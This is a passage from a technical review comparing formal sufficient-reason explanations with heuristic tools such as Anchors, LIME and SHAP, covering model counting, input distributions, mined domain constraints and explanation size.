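Exact counting was infeasible even for networks of this size, so the researchers settled for an approximation. ApproxMC3 adds random constraints to the formula, each of which removes about half of the solutions, until a SAT solver can list those that remain. If 40 solutions are left after ten such constraints, the estimate is 40 × 2¹⁰, or 40,960. The user sets a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ, and the program guarantees that

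true count / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × true count

with probability at least 1 − δ. Narodytska and colleagues used the default values, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. Each count is therefore within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with probability at least 0.8.

The precision is a ratio of two such counts. Their errors can point in opposite directions, so the ratio may be wrong by a factor of up to 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. Each count has up to a 20 per cent chance of falling outside its bounds, so the combined guarantee holds with a probability of at least 0.6. For a rule with a measured precision of 0.67, this allows any true value from 0.21 to 1, which means the guarantee alone can't rule out Anchors' figure of 0.99.

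In practice the errors are much smaller. Narodytska and colleagues cite an observed error of 0.037 from earlier tests of the counter, and report similar errors in their own preliminary experiments, even for ratios. If both counts are off by 3.7 per cent in opposite directions, a measured 0.67 corresponds to a true value between 0.62 and 0.72. Errors of that size cannot produce a gap of 0.13, let alone 0.34. The evidence for the gaps therefore depends on the counter's usual accuracy, which makes it good evidence but weaker than a proof.

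Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, avoid one of the two errors by calculating the denominator exactly. They multiply the numbers of values that the free features can take, as in the 32 combinations for the pit viper, so only the numerator needs an estimate. With the 2019 settings, this would have reduced the possible error over all inputs from a factor of 3.24 to 1.8, and raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.8.

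Ordinary random sampling gives a tighter guarantee still. If every combination is allowed, one can fix the values in the rule, draw the others at random, run the model and record how often the prediction stays the same. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the true precision, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent probability, this comes to 18,445 runs of the model, which takes little time for a network with 25 units per layer. Izza and colleagues found that sampling and counting gave similar results for precision thresholds up to 0.97, and that sampling was much faster. Narodytska and colleagues acknowledge that sampling would have been enough for their first experiment, but they chose a counter because it also works with constraints on the inputs. If the constraints exclude nearly all random inputs, a sampler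 that checks inputs only after drawing them discards almost every one.

According to Ignatiev's summary, tighter settings for the counter required too much computation for these networks in 2019, but researchers now use them on other models. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026), which counts inputs for which a small change has a large effect on the output, runs ApproxMC with both parameters at 0.1. With those settings, a ratio of two counts would be within a factor of 1.21 of the true ratio with probability at least 0.8.

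### The precision depends on the distribution

The main objection to the study is that it weights inputs differently from Anchors. Narodytska and colleagues present their ratio as exactly the precision that Anchors estimates, but this would be true only if Anchors drew every combination of input values equally often. Ribeiro and colleagues instead sample whole rows of real data, so common combinations carry more weight and combinations missing from the data carry none. Anchors' estimate that a rule holds for 99 per cent of the inputs it draws may therefore be correct, even though the counter correctly finds that the rule holds for 65 per cent of all combinations.

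The precision of the pit viper rule can vary widely with the distribution used to measure it. If a reptile house's records list 95 pit vipers and five toads, all 100 animals satisfy the rule and the model classifies the 95 pit vipers as reptiles, so the precision is 95 per cent. If all 32 combinations are equally likely, it is 9 per cent, but eight of those combinations have both a backbone and six legs, which no real animal has.

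Equal weighting is not neutral either, because the result depends on how the features are recorded. The 9 per cent figure comes from treating "six legs" as a yes/no feature, so half of the combinations have six legs. The Zoo dataset records six possible numbers of legs (0, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8). If each is equally likely, only a sixth of the combinations have six legs, and the precision rises to 15/96, or about 16 per cent, even though the model, the rule and the animals are the same. For the adult dataset, the researchers divided ages into ranges such as 37 to 48, and different ranges would also have given different counts.

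The 2019 experiment cannot separate the effect of the weighting on each gap from the effect of errors in Anchors' estimates. One could separate the two by measuring the same rules on fresh inputs drawn the way Anchors draws them, or by having Anchors sample uniformly, as researchers later did in a comparison of explanation sizes. The counts do establish that the reported 0.99 does not carry over to the whole input space. Narodytska and colleagues go beyond this result when they call Anchors' estimates unrealistically high, since an estimate can be accurate for the distribution it refers to.

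### How reliable Anchors' own estimate is

In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) bounded the sampling error of a simplified version of Anchors for text that checks every possible rule with the same number of samples. They proved that, for a document of b words and n samples per rule, the probability that at least one rule's estimated precision is off by more than t is at most 2^(b+1) × e^(−2nt²). For a 20-word review, about 3,500 samples per rule are enough to estimate the precision of all of the roughly one million possible rules to within 0.05, with 95 per cent probability. The real program divides its samples unevenly among the candidate rules, so the bound does not apply to it directly.

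"True precision" here still means precision under Anchors' own sampling, and Lopardo and colleagues show how that sampling can produce a strange rule. In their example, a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". By default, the Anchors code for text replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder, with probability one half. (The 2018 paper instead describes substituting similar words.) If a review contains "good" once and "very" four times, the rule "good" has a precision of 15/16, or 93.75 per cent, because at least one "very" survives in that share of altered copies. This is below the threshold, so the rule must contain both words. With a fifth "very", the precision rises to 31/32, or 96.9 per cent, and Anchors accepts "good" alone as the rule. The estimate is correct for altered copies of that review, but it doesn't cover the many other reviews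 that contain "good" without "very", none of which the classifier calls positive.

Real data provide a better test of whether a rule carries over to other inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define the "sufficiency" of an explanation as the share of inputs it applies to that receive the same prediction, under the distribution of inputs the model receives in use. For Anchors, this equals precision. In one example, a rule for a boosted-tree model of the adult data applied to 1,690 test rows, and the prediction was the same for 1,655 of them, or 97.9 per cent. The rule therefore exceeded the 0.95 threshold Anchors had used, on data of the kind it came from.

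For a text classifier, the average sufficiency of Anchors' explanations was only 0.61. This figure is hard to interpret because the estimator assigns zero to any explanation that applies to no other document in the sample. Even an explanation that highlighted every word of its document scored zero, although its sufficiency is 1 by definition. A low score may mean that the rules fail or that they are too specific to check.

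Dasgupta and colleagues also split the adult test data at random into two populations with different income mixes. People earning at most $50,000 had a 75 per cent chance of being placed in the first population, and people earning more had a 75 per cent chance of being placed in the second. They then measured how often people with the same explanation received the same prediction, a related property that they call consistency. Of the four tools tested, Anchors scored highest in the first population, with 0.934, and SHAP scored highest in the second, with 0.885, so even the ranking of explanation tools can depend on the population used.

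More recent work on Anchors has kept the original definition of precision. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, speed up the search by reusing partial rules from earlier explanations. For sentiment predictions by the language model Llama 3 8B, their method was 8.74 times as fast and needed 87 per cent fewer samples, with nearly the same precision. But they measure that precision on altered copies of the input, so the result shows that the faster version agrees with the original, not that either version's rules hold more widely. They also set δ to 0.6, so under their definition of an anchor a rule needs only a 40 per cent probability of reaching the precision threshold, compared with 95 per cent in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments.

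Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) came closest to repeating the 2019 comparison, in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*. They trained neural networks on 25 datasets, ran Anchors with a limit of five conditions per rule, and tested the rules on uniformly drawn inputs. The average error ranged from 28 per cent on the hepatitis dataset to 97 per cent on credit approval. On adult it was 44 per cent, somewhat worse than the roughly one third that Narodytska and colleagues found. Their own method uses a constraint solver to find a rule with few errors on a set of samples. With the same limit, its average error on adult was 19 per cent, so Anchors had missed short rules that hold for more of the input space.

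Two features of this experiment make Anchors look worse. Koriche and colleagues blame several of the worst results, including the one on credit approval, on rules that predicted a different class from the model's. The limit of five conditions may also have stopped the search before a rule was precise enough. Another problem is that many test inputs were impossible. The researchers divided each numerical feature into three ranges, gave each range an on/off switch, and set all the switches at random, so a measurement could fall in more than one range or in none. The iris dataset has four measurements per flower, and each has a 3/8 chance of falling in exactly one range, so only about 2 per cent of the random inputs describe a possible flower.

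## Excluding inputs that cannot occur

Impossible inputs, such as the never-married husbands that the 2019 test allowed as counterexamples, can distort both proofs and random samples. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022 but added rules about which feature values can occur together. With these rules, the share of Anchors explanations that passed for boosted trees rose from 13.85 to 73.0 per cent.

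### How a constraint changes the test

A domain constraint is a rule saying which combinations of feature values are possible. Write φ(x) for the statement that an input x satisfies all the constraints. A set S of features is then sufficient for the prediction c on an instance v if

for every x in F: if φ(x), and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

The condition φ(x) is the only addition to the earlier definition. Yu and colleagues keep the same deletion algorithm and add the constraints to the formula given to the reasoner, which can then return only counterexamples that satisfy them.

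In the Zoo example, no real animal has both a backbone and six legs. Adding this constraint removes "not six legs" from both sufficient reasons for the pit viper, because each also includes the backbone. Each reason then has five features instead of six. The Anchors rule for the pit viper is still incorrect, because the toad satisfies the constraint and remains a counterexample.

Constraints only remove inputs, so an explanation that is sufficient without them is still sufficient with them. The deletion algorithm can then drop any of its features that have become unnecessary. Yu and colleagues use this argument to prove that every sufficient reason computed without constraints contains one that is sufficient and minimal under them. Constraints can therefore make the smallest sufficient reason smaller, but not larger.

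However, constraints can also create sufficient reasons unrelated to the old ones. Yu and colleagues give the example of a model with three yes/no features, a, b and c, that predicts 1 if at least two of them are 1. For the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, the only sufficient reason is the pair a and b. But suppose c is 0 only when a and b are both 1. Then "c = 0" becomes a sufficient reason by itself, although c = 0 counts against the prediction in the model.

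An example in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that a new reason can also be longer than the old one. The model has 11 yes/no features and returns the value of the last one. The constraint is that the last feature is 1 exactly when at least five of the other ten are. If all 11 features are 1, the last feature is the only sufficient reason without the constraint. With the constraint, there are 253 sufficient reasons, because any five of the other ten features are also sufficient. A program that computes only one reason might now return five features instead of one.

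### The example of marital status

Yu and colleagues illustrate the shortening with a simplified version of the adult data and a decision list, a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies determines the prediction:

1. If the person is married, predict an income of at least $50,000.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict less than $50,000.
3. Otherwise, predict at least $50,000.

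The input is a separated man whose relationship is recorded as "not in family". The second rule applies, and the model predicts less than $50,000. Without constraints, the sufficient reason consists of his marital status, relationship and sex. It has to include marital status because the reasoner could otherwise set it to married, and the first rule would then change the prediction.

If we add the constraint that a man who is "not in family" is separated, his relationship and sex imply his marital status. The reasoner can then no longer change his marital status to married while keeping those two values, so the sufficient reason no longer includes marital status, only relationship and sex.

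This constraint holds for the six people in the paper's sample, but not for people in general, since a man living outside a family may be divorced or never have married. The error is harmless here because the explanation only requires that he is not married. In other cases, a false constraint could exclude a real counterexample.

### Mining rules from data

To obtain constraints automatically, Yu and colleagues removed the class column from each dataset and treated each feature in turn as the prediction target. A MaxSAT solver then listed short if-then rules that predict the feature's value from other features and that no row of the data violates. One such rule is "if the relationship is husband, the status is married".

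The same rule can be written in several forms. "A married man is a husband" is logically equivalent to "a married person who is not a husband is female", and to "a man who is not a husband is not married". The program keeps one form and blocks the others. In the main experiments, the researchers used only rules up to size five, an average of 1,964 per dataset. They left out longer rules because explanations seldom relied on them, although on the recidivism data more than a quarter of the useful rules were longer.

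They checked the rules by five-fold cross-validation, mining rules from four fifths of the data and testing them on the remaining fifth. On average, about 99 per cent of the held-out rows satisfied a given rule.

That figure is less reassuring than it seems, because a row complies with an if-then rule whenever it does not meet the rule's conditions. If a rule applies to 2 per cent of rows and is wrong about half of them, 99 per cent of rows still comply. Small error rates also add up, because the test treats an input as impossible if it breaks even one rule. With 1,964 rules of average accuracy, a new row would break about 18 on average, although a few unusual rows could account for most of the violations.

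### The grades with and without constraints

The researchers divided the numerical features of 24 public datasets into four, five or six intervals, which produced 62 versions. They trained decision lists, boosted trees (25 per class, of depth 3) and binarized neural networks on 80 per cent of the rows in each version. Average accuracy on the remaining rows was between 76 and 80 per cent. The researchers ran LIME, SHAP and Anchors with default settings. The table gives the average percentage of explanations that were sufficient, which the paper calls correct even if they contained unnecessary features.

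| Tool | Constraints | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Without | 6.06 | 38.26 | 8.2 |
| | With | 31.06 | 60.63 | 47.88 |
| SHAP | Without | 49.47 | 72.89 | 58.89 |
| | With | 91.72 | 93.75 | 95.0 |
| Anchors | Without | 24.03 | 13.85 | 6.57 |
| | With | 73.85 | 73.0 | 70.1 |

The constraints affect only the grading, so if an explanation fails without them and passes with them, all its counterexamples broke a mined rule. On boosted trees, 86.15 per cent of Anchors rules failed without constraints and 27.0 per cent failed with them, so about two thirds of the failures depended entirely on inputs that the constraints exclude. For Anchors, the proportion is similar on the other two kinds of model, while it is higher for SHAP (77 to 88 per cent) and lower for LIME (27 to 43 per cent).

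The large change for Anchors is consistent with its sampling of whole rows, which rarely produces the impossible combinations that a solver can use as counterexamples. The constraints also reduce the number of features that an explanation needs. For boosted trees on the adult data, the smallest sufficient reason shrank from an average of 5.02 features to 2.84, so a rule with two or three conditions was much more likely to pass.

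Between 26 and 30 per cent of Anchors rules still failed, but these percentages do not distinguish between two possible kinds of failure. Some rules probably have exceptions in real data, which a precision threshold of 95 per cent allows. Others may fail only on impossible inputs that no mined rule excludes.

The ranking of the tools depends on which inputs count as possible. Without constraints on the inputs, LIME did better than Anchors on boosted trees and slightly better on binarized networks. With constraints, Anchors did better than LIME on all three kinds of model.

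Yu and colleagues used a formal method to remove unnecessary features from the explanations that passed, and the vast majority from each tool became shorter. They shrank more with constraints, which make more features unnecessary but don't change the original heuristic explanation. For example, if an explanation lists both "husband" and "married", the constraint that husbands are married makes "married" unnecessary.

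### Why keeping every supporting feature raises the score

SHAP's results depend heavily on how Yu and colleagues turned its scores into sets of features. For both SHAP and LIME, they kept every feature whose score supports the prediction.

For example, a model might have ten features, each 0 or 1, and predict "yes" if at least three are 1. For an input in which eight are 1, SHAP gives those eight positive scores and the other two negative scores, so the set contains all eight. The set is sufficient, but any three of the eight would have been enough.

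For this model, a set chosen by sign is always sufficient for a "yes" prediction, because the features it leaves out are all 0 and changing any of them to 1 only adds support. SHAP could therefore get a perfect score without identifying a small group of features that guarantees the prediction. When features have more than two possible values, one that counts against the prediction might still change to a value that counts against it even more, so the sign method doesn't guarantee a sufficient set in general.

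Ignatiev and colleagues (2019) would have graded the set of eight as redundant. They also capped the length of LIME's sets and used different models and datasets.

These differences affect the results even before any constraint applies. If redundant explanations count as correct in both studies, SHAP passed about 42 per cent of the time in the earlier test and 72.89 per cent of the time on boosted trees in 2022. Anchors passed about 36 and 13.85 per cent of the time, respectively. SHAP appears to have improved greatly and Anchors to have become much worse, so little can be learned about the effect of constraints by comparing the two studies. It is much safer to compare the results with and without constraints within the 2022 study.

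LIME scored far lower than SHAP even though the researchers selected its features in the same way. Its feature sets may have been smaller, or they may have left out more of the features that matter. The correctness percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

### When a constraint is wrong

The strictest constraint derivable from a dataset is that only the inputs in it are possible. Cooper and Amgoud study this case. A set of features is then sufficient if every row that matches the explained input on those features has the same prediction. Checking this takes a single pass through the data, without a solver or access to the model's internals.

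The disadvantage is that the result may not be true of the model. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, in *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests* (2024), give an example with four binary features and a sample of seven of the 16 possible inputs. The model makes the same prediction for every sampled input in which the first feature is 1, so that feature alone passes as a sufficient reason. But the model makes the other prediction for two of the eight possible inputs in which the first feature is 1, and neither is in the sample.

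If mined rules could be any length, they would lead to the same result, because a long enough rule can exclude any single combination missing from the data. The limit of five leaves many unseen inputs in the test. The 2022 grades therefore come from a test that covers more than the available rows but less than the whole input space.

A model can receive an input that violates a constraint even when the constraint is true of the world. For example, a clerk may record a husband as never married, and the model will still return a prediction. An explanation that relies on the constraint guarantees nothing about that record. Yu and colleagues address this by showing the user which rules an explanation depends on. Their program first checks whether the explanation is sufficient without any rules. If it isn't, the program removes rules one by one as long as the explanation remains sufficient, and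 reports the remaining ones. A user who doubts one of these rules can reject the explanation.

A different problem arises when the input being explained breaks a mined rule. If an explanation includes the conflicting values, no permitted input satisfies it, so it has no counterexample and passes automatically. The proofs in the 2022 paper assume that the input satisfies the constraints, which excludes this case. Before measuring the size of explanations in *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations*, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2025) discarded test inputs that violated a mined rule.

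The experiments used decision trees and random forests on 13 datasets, with up to 100,000 mined rules per dataset, none of which had an exception in the training data. For random forests, the average reduction in explanation size ranged from zero on the balance dataset to 96.7 per cent on cnae. The four largest reductions came from cnae, which has 856 features and 1,080 rows, and from three datasets with fewer than 200 rows. With so few rows or so many features, many rules probably hold by chance, so some of these short explanations may depend on rules that do not hold outside the sample.

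Not all constraints carry this risk. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024), by the same four researchers who wrote the paper with the random-forest example, lists three sources of constraints: how the data encode each feature, the user's knowledge, and data mining. If a model tests whether an income is at least $40,000 and whether it is at least $30,000, the first condition implies the second by definition. The software library PyXAI can apply such constraints automatically, according to its *Theories* page.

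Constraints can also make explanations harder to compute. For a decision tree, finding one sufficient reason takes polynomial time without constraints, but the 2024 paper proves that it is NP-hard when the constraints can be any logical formula. This is true even for a tree with a single test, because working out what the constraints imply can itself be hard. The problem can still be solved in polynomial time for many simple constraints, such as rules that two values of a feature cannot occur together. In the 2022 experiments, adding the mined rules changed the average time per sufficient reason from 80 to 82 milliseconds for boosted trees and from 196 to 152 milliseconds for binarized networks.

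### Explanations that name unused features

With constraints, a sufficient reason can contain a feature that the model does not use, which never happens without them. Suppose a model bases its prediction only on a person's sex, and a constraint says that only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "pregnant" is then a sufficient reason, because it implies the one value that the model does use. The explanation contains a feature that has no influence on the model's output, even though the constraint is true and the logic is valid. Cooper and Amgoud call such reasons superfluous. If a heuristic tool returned "pregnant" as its whole explanation, it would count as both sufficient and minimal under the constrained test.

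Cooper and Amgoud propose keeping a sufficient reason only if no other sufficient reason applies to all the same possible inputs and more. For example, "female" replaces "pregnant" when both are sufficient reasons, because it applies to every pregnant woman and to other women too. Testing whether a set is sufficient is co-NP-complete, but testing whether a sufficient set also passes this filter is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder.

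## Comparing the size of explanations

A heuristic explanation can contain unnecessary features, and several studies have graded explanations by length as well as correctness, usually because people find short explanations easier to use.

The simplest measure of an explanation's size is the number of features it includes. For a rule, this is usually the number of conditions. For a list of scores, the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes counting the features whose scores exceed a threshold, so the size depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

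Another measure, redundancy, is the number of features that the deletion algorithm can remove from a sufficient explanation. Most of the heuristic explanations that passed the 2022 test with constraints had redundant features. One can also compare an explanation with the smallest sufficient reason for the same prediction. Suppose a model predicts "yes" if x₁ is 1 or if x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and the input has all three equal to 1. The pair x₂ and x₃ has no redundancy, because dropping either feature loses the guarantee. But x₁ is sufficient by itself, so the pair is one feature longer than the smallest reason.

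An explanation can also be shorter than the smallest sufficient reason, but only if it is incorrect, like the Anchors rule for the pit viper.

### Why the smallest reason is hard to find

The deletion algorithm needs only one query per feature to find a minimal reason, but it may miss a smaller one made up of different features. With 21 features, there are 54,264 possible sets of six, and showing that one of them is not sufficient reveals little about most of the others.

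*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that the difficulty of checking and finding small sufficient sets depends on the model. For a decision tree, a program can check whether a set is sufficient in polynomial time, but deciding whether a sufficient set of a given size exists is NP-complete. For a neural network, checking sufficiency is co-NP-complete, and deciding whether a set of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. For a single linear unit, both problems take polynomial time, because a program can rank the features by how much they support the prediction and take them from the top.

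In the 2019 experiment, the extra work shortened the average reason considerably on german but not on lending. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) found substantially smaller reasons on all nine of its benchmarks by searching for the smallest ones instead of using greedy deletion. The search was also faster than deletion on most of the nine. The models were neural additive models, which sum the outputs of small networks that each use only a few features.

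### Size means little without precision

An explanation with no features is as short as possible, and its precision is simply the share of all inputs that receive the same prediction. Explanations of equal size can also differ greatly in precision. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an example with five yes/no features. The model predicts 1 if

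5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ + 2x₄ − x₅ ≥ 5.

For the input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), the model predicts 1. Fixing x₁ and x₃ preserves this prediction for 7/8 of the combinations of the other features, while fixing x₂ and x₅ preserves it for 1/8.

A fair comparison therefore sets a required precision and asks how few features can reach it. A set S meets the threshold δ if

P( κ(z) = c, given that zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S ) ≥ δ,

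with z drawn from a stated distribution. A probabilistic sufficient reason is a set that meets this threshold and has no smaller subset that does. If δ is 1 and every combination of values has some chance of occurring, it is an ordinary sufficient reason.

Like Anchors, *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) uses the distribution of the data, so its guarantees concern realistic inputs. Most work on formal methods weights all combinations of feature values equally.

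For the pit viper, dropping the tail feature from a six-feature sufficient reason lowers precision to 3/4, so five features are enough at δ = 0.75. At the usual Anchors threshold of 0.95, the explanation still needs six.

In other models, accepting slightly lower precision makes explanations much smaller. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes/no features, in which the first has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1 each. The model predicts 1 if the total is at least 1,250. If all the features are 1, a sufficient reason must contain the first feature and 250 others. But if only the first is fixed and the others are random, about 500 of them will be 1, and the chance of fewer than 250 is negligible. The first feature alone therefore gives a precision above 0.999999, although guaranteeing the prediction requires 251 features.

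Subercaseaux and colleagues also proved that for any two thresholds, however close, there are linear models for which the higher threshold requires an explanation with many times more features. Comparing the sizes of two explanations can therefore be misleading even when their precisions are 0.94 and 0.95. A method that checks only a sample of inputs has a similar advantage in size, because its explanations need to exclude only the exceptions in that sample.

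### Why deletion can stop too early

Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, but adding one to a probabilistic reason can lower its precision. In the five-feature example, fixing x₁ and x₃ gives a precision of 7/8. Fixing x₅ as well lowers it to 3/4, because the value of x₅ counts against the prediction.

As a result, the deletion algorithm can get stuck. Suppose a model has two features, each with the possible values 1, 2 and 3, and predicts "no" if exactly one of them is 1 and "yes" otherwise. For the input where both are 1, fixing both features gives a precision of 1, and fixing only one gives 1/3. At a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm therefore keeps both. Yet the empty set also meets the threshold, because the model predicts "yes" for five of the nine possible inputs. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls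 a set locally minimal if removing any single feature takes it below the threshold, even though removing several at once might not.

Finding a probabilistic sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that this difficulty disappears if the explanation covers the whole model and its precision is averaged over all inputs. Adding a feature never lowers that average, so deleting features one at a time works again.

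### Anchors and probabilistic reasons on decision trees

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) compared the size and precision of Anchors rules with those of probabilistic reasons in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*. They chose decision trees because a program can calculate precision exactly for them. Each input follows a single path from the root to a leaf, so the program can count the inputs on each path and add up the counts. In their example, three features have four, four and two possible values. Fixing the third feature leaves 16 inputs, of which 15 receive the same prediction, so that feature alone is enough at a threshold of 0.93.

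The researchers trained trees with between 71 and 3,261 nodes on seven public datasets. They used an SMT solver to find the smallest reason for each of up to 500 training inputs per dataset, at thresholds of 1, 0.95 and 0.90. They ran Anchors with its default threshold of 0.95, first on the training data and then on data sampled uniformly from the input space. The table gives the average number of features, with the average precision in brackets. All the precisions weight every combination equally.

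| Dataset | Smallest, δ = 1 | Smallest, δ = 0.95 | Smallest, δ = 0.90 | Anchors, training data | Anchors, uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.8 (100%) | 6.2 (98.4%) | 5.6 (94.6%) | 7.0 (76.8%) | 10.0 (93.7%) |
| Dermatology | 4.4 (100%) | 4.1 (99.7%) | 4.0 (98.8%) | 4.8 (32.9%) | 13.1 (87.2%) |
| Kr-vs-kp | 4.8 (100%) | 3.9 (98.1%) | 3.2 (95.4%) | 7.9 (69.4%) | 3.6 (97.3%) |
| Letter | 8.2 (100%) | 8.0 (99.6%) | 7.7 (97.7%) | 13.2 (71.3%) | 13.7 (66.3%) |
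| Soybean | 6.4 (100%) | 6.4 (99.8%) | 6.1 (98.1%) | 8.6 (33.6%) | 19.2 (75.0%) |
| Spambase | 7.4 (100%) | 3.7 (96.1%) | 2.4 (92.4%) | 6.3 (63.3%) | 28.0 (65.3%) |
| Texture | 6.2 (100%) | 5.4 (99.3%) | 5.4 (98.5%) | 16.5 (32.2%) | 17.5 (31.6%) |

With the training data, the average Anchors rule was longer than the average fully sufficient reason on six of the seven datasets. The exception was spambase, where Anchors rules averaged 6.3 features, although 3.7 were enough for 95 per cent precision. Anchors rules were both longer and less precise here, whereas for boosted trees in 2019 Anchors could be said to have traded precision for brevity.

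The low precision in the first run could be due to the difference between the training data and the uniform distribution used for grading. The second run removes most of that difference. Precision rose on five datasets, with the largest gain on dermatology, from 32.9 to 87.2 per cent, and fell slightly on texture and letter. The rules also became longer on every dataset except the chess endgame dataset kr-vs-kp. The choice of distribution therefore explains only part of the shortfall. Izza and colleagues do not identify the remaining cause, though they note that the Anchors code can generate samples from outside the distribution it is given.

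Anchors did well on kr-vs-kp in the second run, where its rules averaged 3.6 features and 97.3 per cent precision. On average, they were slightly shorter than the smallest reasons at a threshold of 0.95, perhaps because some of them fell below that threshold.

Many features in the Anchors rules do not appear on the input's path through the tree. With the training data, the share of such features ranged from 26.8 per cent on adult to 80.6 per cent on texture. With uniform data, it ranged from 16.6 per cent on kr-vs-kp to 86.2 per cent on spambase. Izza and colleagues treat this as a weakness of Anchors, since the tree reached its prediction without testing those features.

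However, a feature outside the path can still guarantee the prediction. Suppose a tree tests a and b, predicts "yes" if both are 1, and otherwise predicts "yes" only if c is 1. If all three are 1, the input's path contains only a and b, but c = 1 is a sufficient reason by itself. The researchers' solver considers only features on the path, so it would miss this reason, and some of its "smallest" reasons may not be the smallest possible. But on texture, the features outside the path clearly did little to guarantee the prediction, since the rules averaged 16.5 features and had an average precision of only 32.2 per cent.

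How much a lower threshold reduces explanation size depends heavily on the tree. Lowering it from 1 to 0.95 halved the average size on spambase but made no difference on soybean. Among the 254 spambase inputs whose sufficient reasons had more than seven features, the average fell from 10.0 features to 5.1 at a threshold of 0.95 and 3.1 at 0.90.

Deletion can stop too early, but on every dataset and at every threshold, at least 96.4 per cent of its results were minimal in the full sense. Deletion took no more than about 0.01 seconds on average, compared with up to 18 seconds to find the smallest reasons. Anchors' average time ranged from about one second to almost 14 minutes.

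Izza and colleagues obtained similar reductions for naive Bayes classifiers, which combine the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. On the adult dataset, the average explanation shrank from 6.8 to 3.9 features at a threshold of 0.95, with a target size of four. They did not run Anchors on these models.

### Linear classifiers that can abstain

Some classifiers have a reject option, which lets them abstain on uncertain cases and leave the decision to a person. Fernandes and Rocha (2026) studied linear classifiers of this kind in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features and abstains if this score lies between a lower and an upper threshold.

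Their program, MINABRO, finds the smallest sufficient reason. If the score is above the upper threshold, MINABRO calculates the lowest score possible when all the features are free. Fixing a feature at its actual value raises this minimum by a known amount. The program fixes the features with the largest gains first, and stops when the minimum reaches the threshold. No smaller set can work, because at each step the fixed features have the largest total gain of any set of that size.

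For a rejected input, the explanation has to keep the score between the two thresholds. A feature may help a lot with one threshold and little with the other, so a single ranking of features is no longer enough. MINABRO instead solves an integer program that minimises the number of fixed features.

The researchers trained logistic regression models on ten datasets and compared MINABRO with AbLinRO and Anchors. AbLinRO is an earlier formal method that finds minimal reasons but not necessarily the smallest ones. For Anchors, the researchers treated rejection as a third class. The table gives the average number of features in each explanation.

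| Dataset (features) | MINABRO, classified | AbLinRO, classified | Anchors, classified | MINABRO, rejected | AbLinRO, rejected | Anchors, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote (4) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.37 | 2.60 | 2.73 | 1.04 |
| Vertebral column (6) | 4.34 | 4.41 | 2.03 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 1.86 |
| Pima Indians (8) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 2.49 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 5.33 |
| Heart disease (13) | 7.15 | 7.44 | 2.63 | 6.84 | 6.61 | 2.79 |
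| Credit card (29) | 15.76 | 20.33 | 0.19 | 17.33 | 20.44 | 7.56 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 1.69 | 1.69 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Covertype (54) | 20.06 | 22.64 | 4.47 | 43.57 | 44.51 | 5.41 |
| Spambase (57) | 28.20 | 30.19 | 1.24 | 44.03 | 48.89 | 2.17 |
| Sonar (60) | 42.33 | 52.44 | 2.72 | 39.33 | 48.80 | 2.04 |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 (784) | 253.2 | 361.3 | 0.16 | 533.0 | 573.3 | 0.00 |

Anchors usually gave much shorter explanations, but Fernandes and Rocha did not measure their precision. The table therefore can't show whether these explanations were concise or incomplete. Some of the difference arises because a full guarantee requires more features. A linear model with many small weights can require very many, as the 1,000-feature example shows.

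The averages close to zero mean that Anchors often returned a rule with no conditions. On the credit card data, the model gives nearly every input the same prediction, so an empty rule can easily reach 95 per cent precision. Such an imbalance can't explain the empty rules for rejected images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The model rejected only about 7 per cent of the test images, so a rule that predicts rejection for every image would be wrong about most of them. Fernandes and Rocha suggest that Anchors' sampling has difficulty finding complex rules when there are many features.

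The comparison between the two formal methods is fairer because both guarantee the result. MINABRO's explanations for classified inputs were about 30 per cent shorter than AbLinRO's on MNIST and 19 per cent shorter on sonar, but there was little or no difference on the datasets with few features. One pair of figures is inconsistent, because MINABRO's reasons for rejected heart disease cases are supposed to be the smallest but average 6.84 features, while AbLinRO's average 6.61. Some figures for rejected inputs also come from very few cases, including three for Pima Indians and three for MNIST.

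MINABRO was the fastest method on every dataset. Its average time per explanation was between 1.4 and 23 milliseconds for classified inputs, and at most 167 milliseconds for rejected ones. AbLinRO took between 0.17 and 68 seconds, and Anchors between 0.06 seconds and about five minutes.

### Do people understand shorter explanations better?

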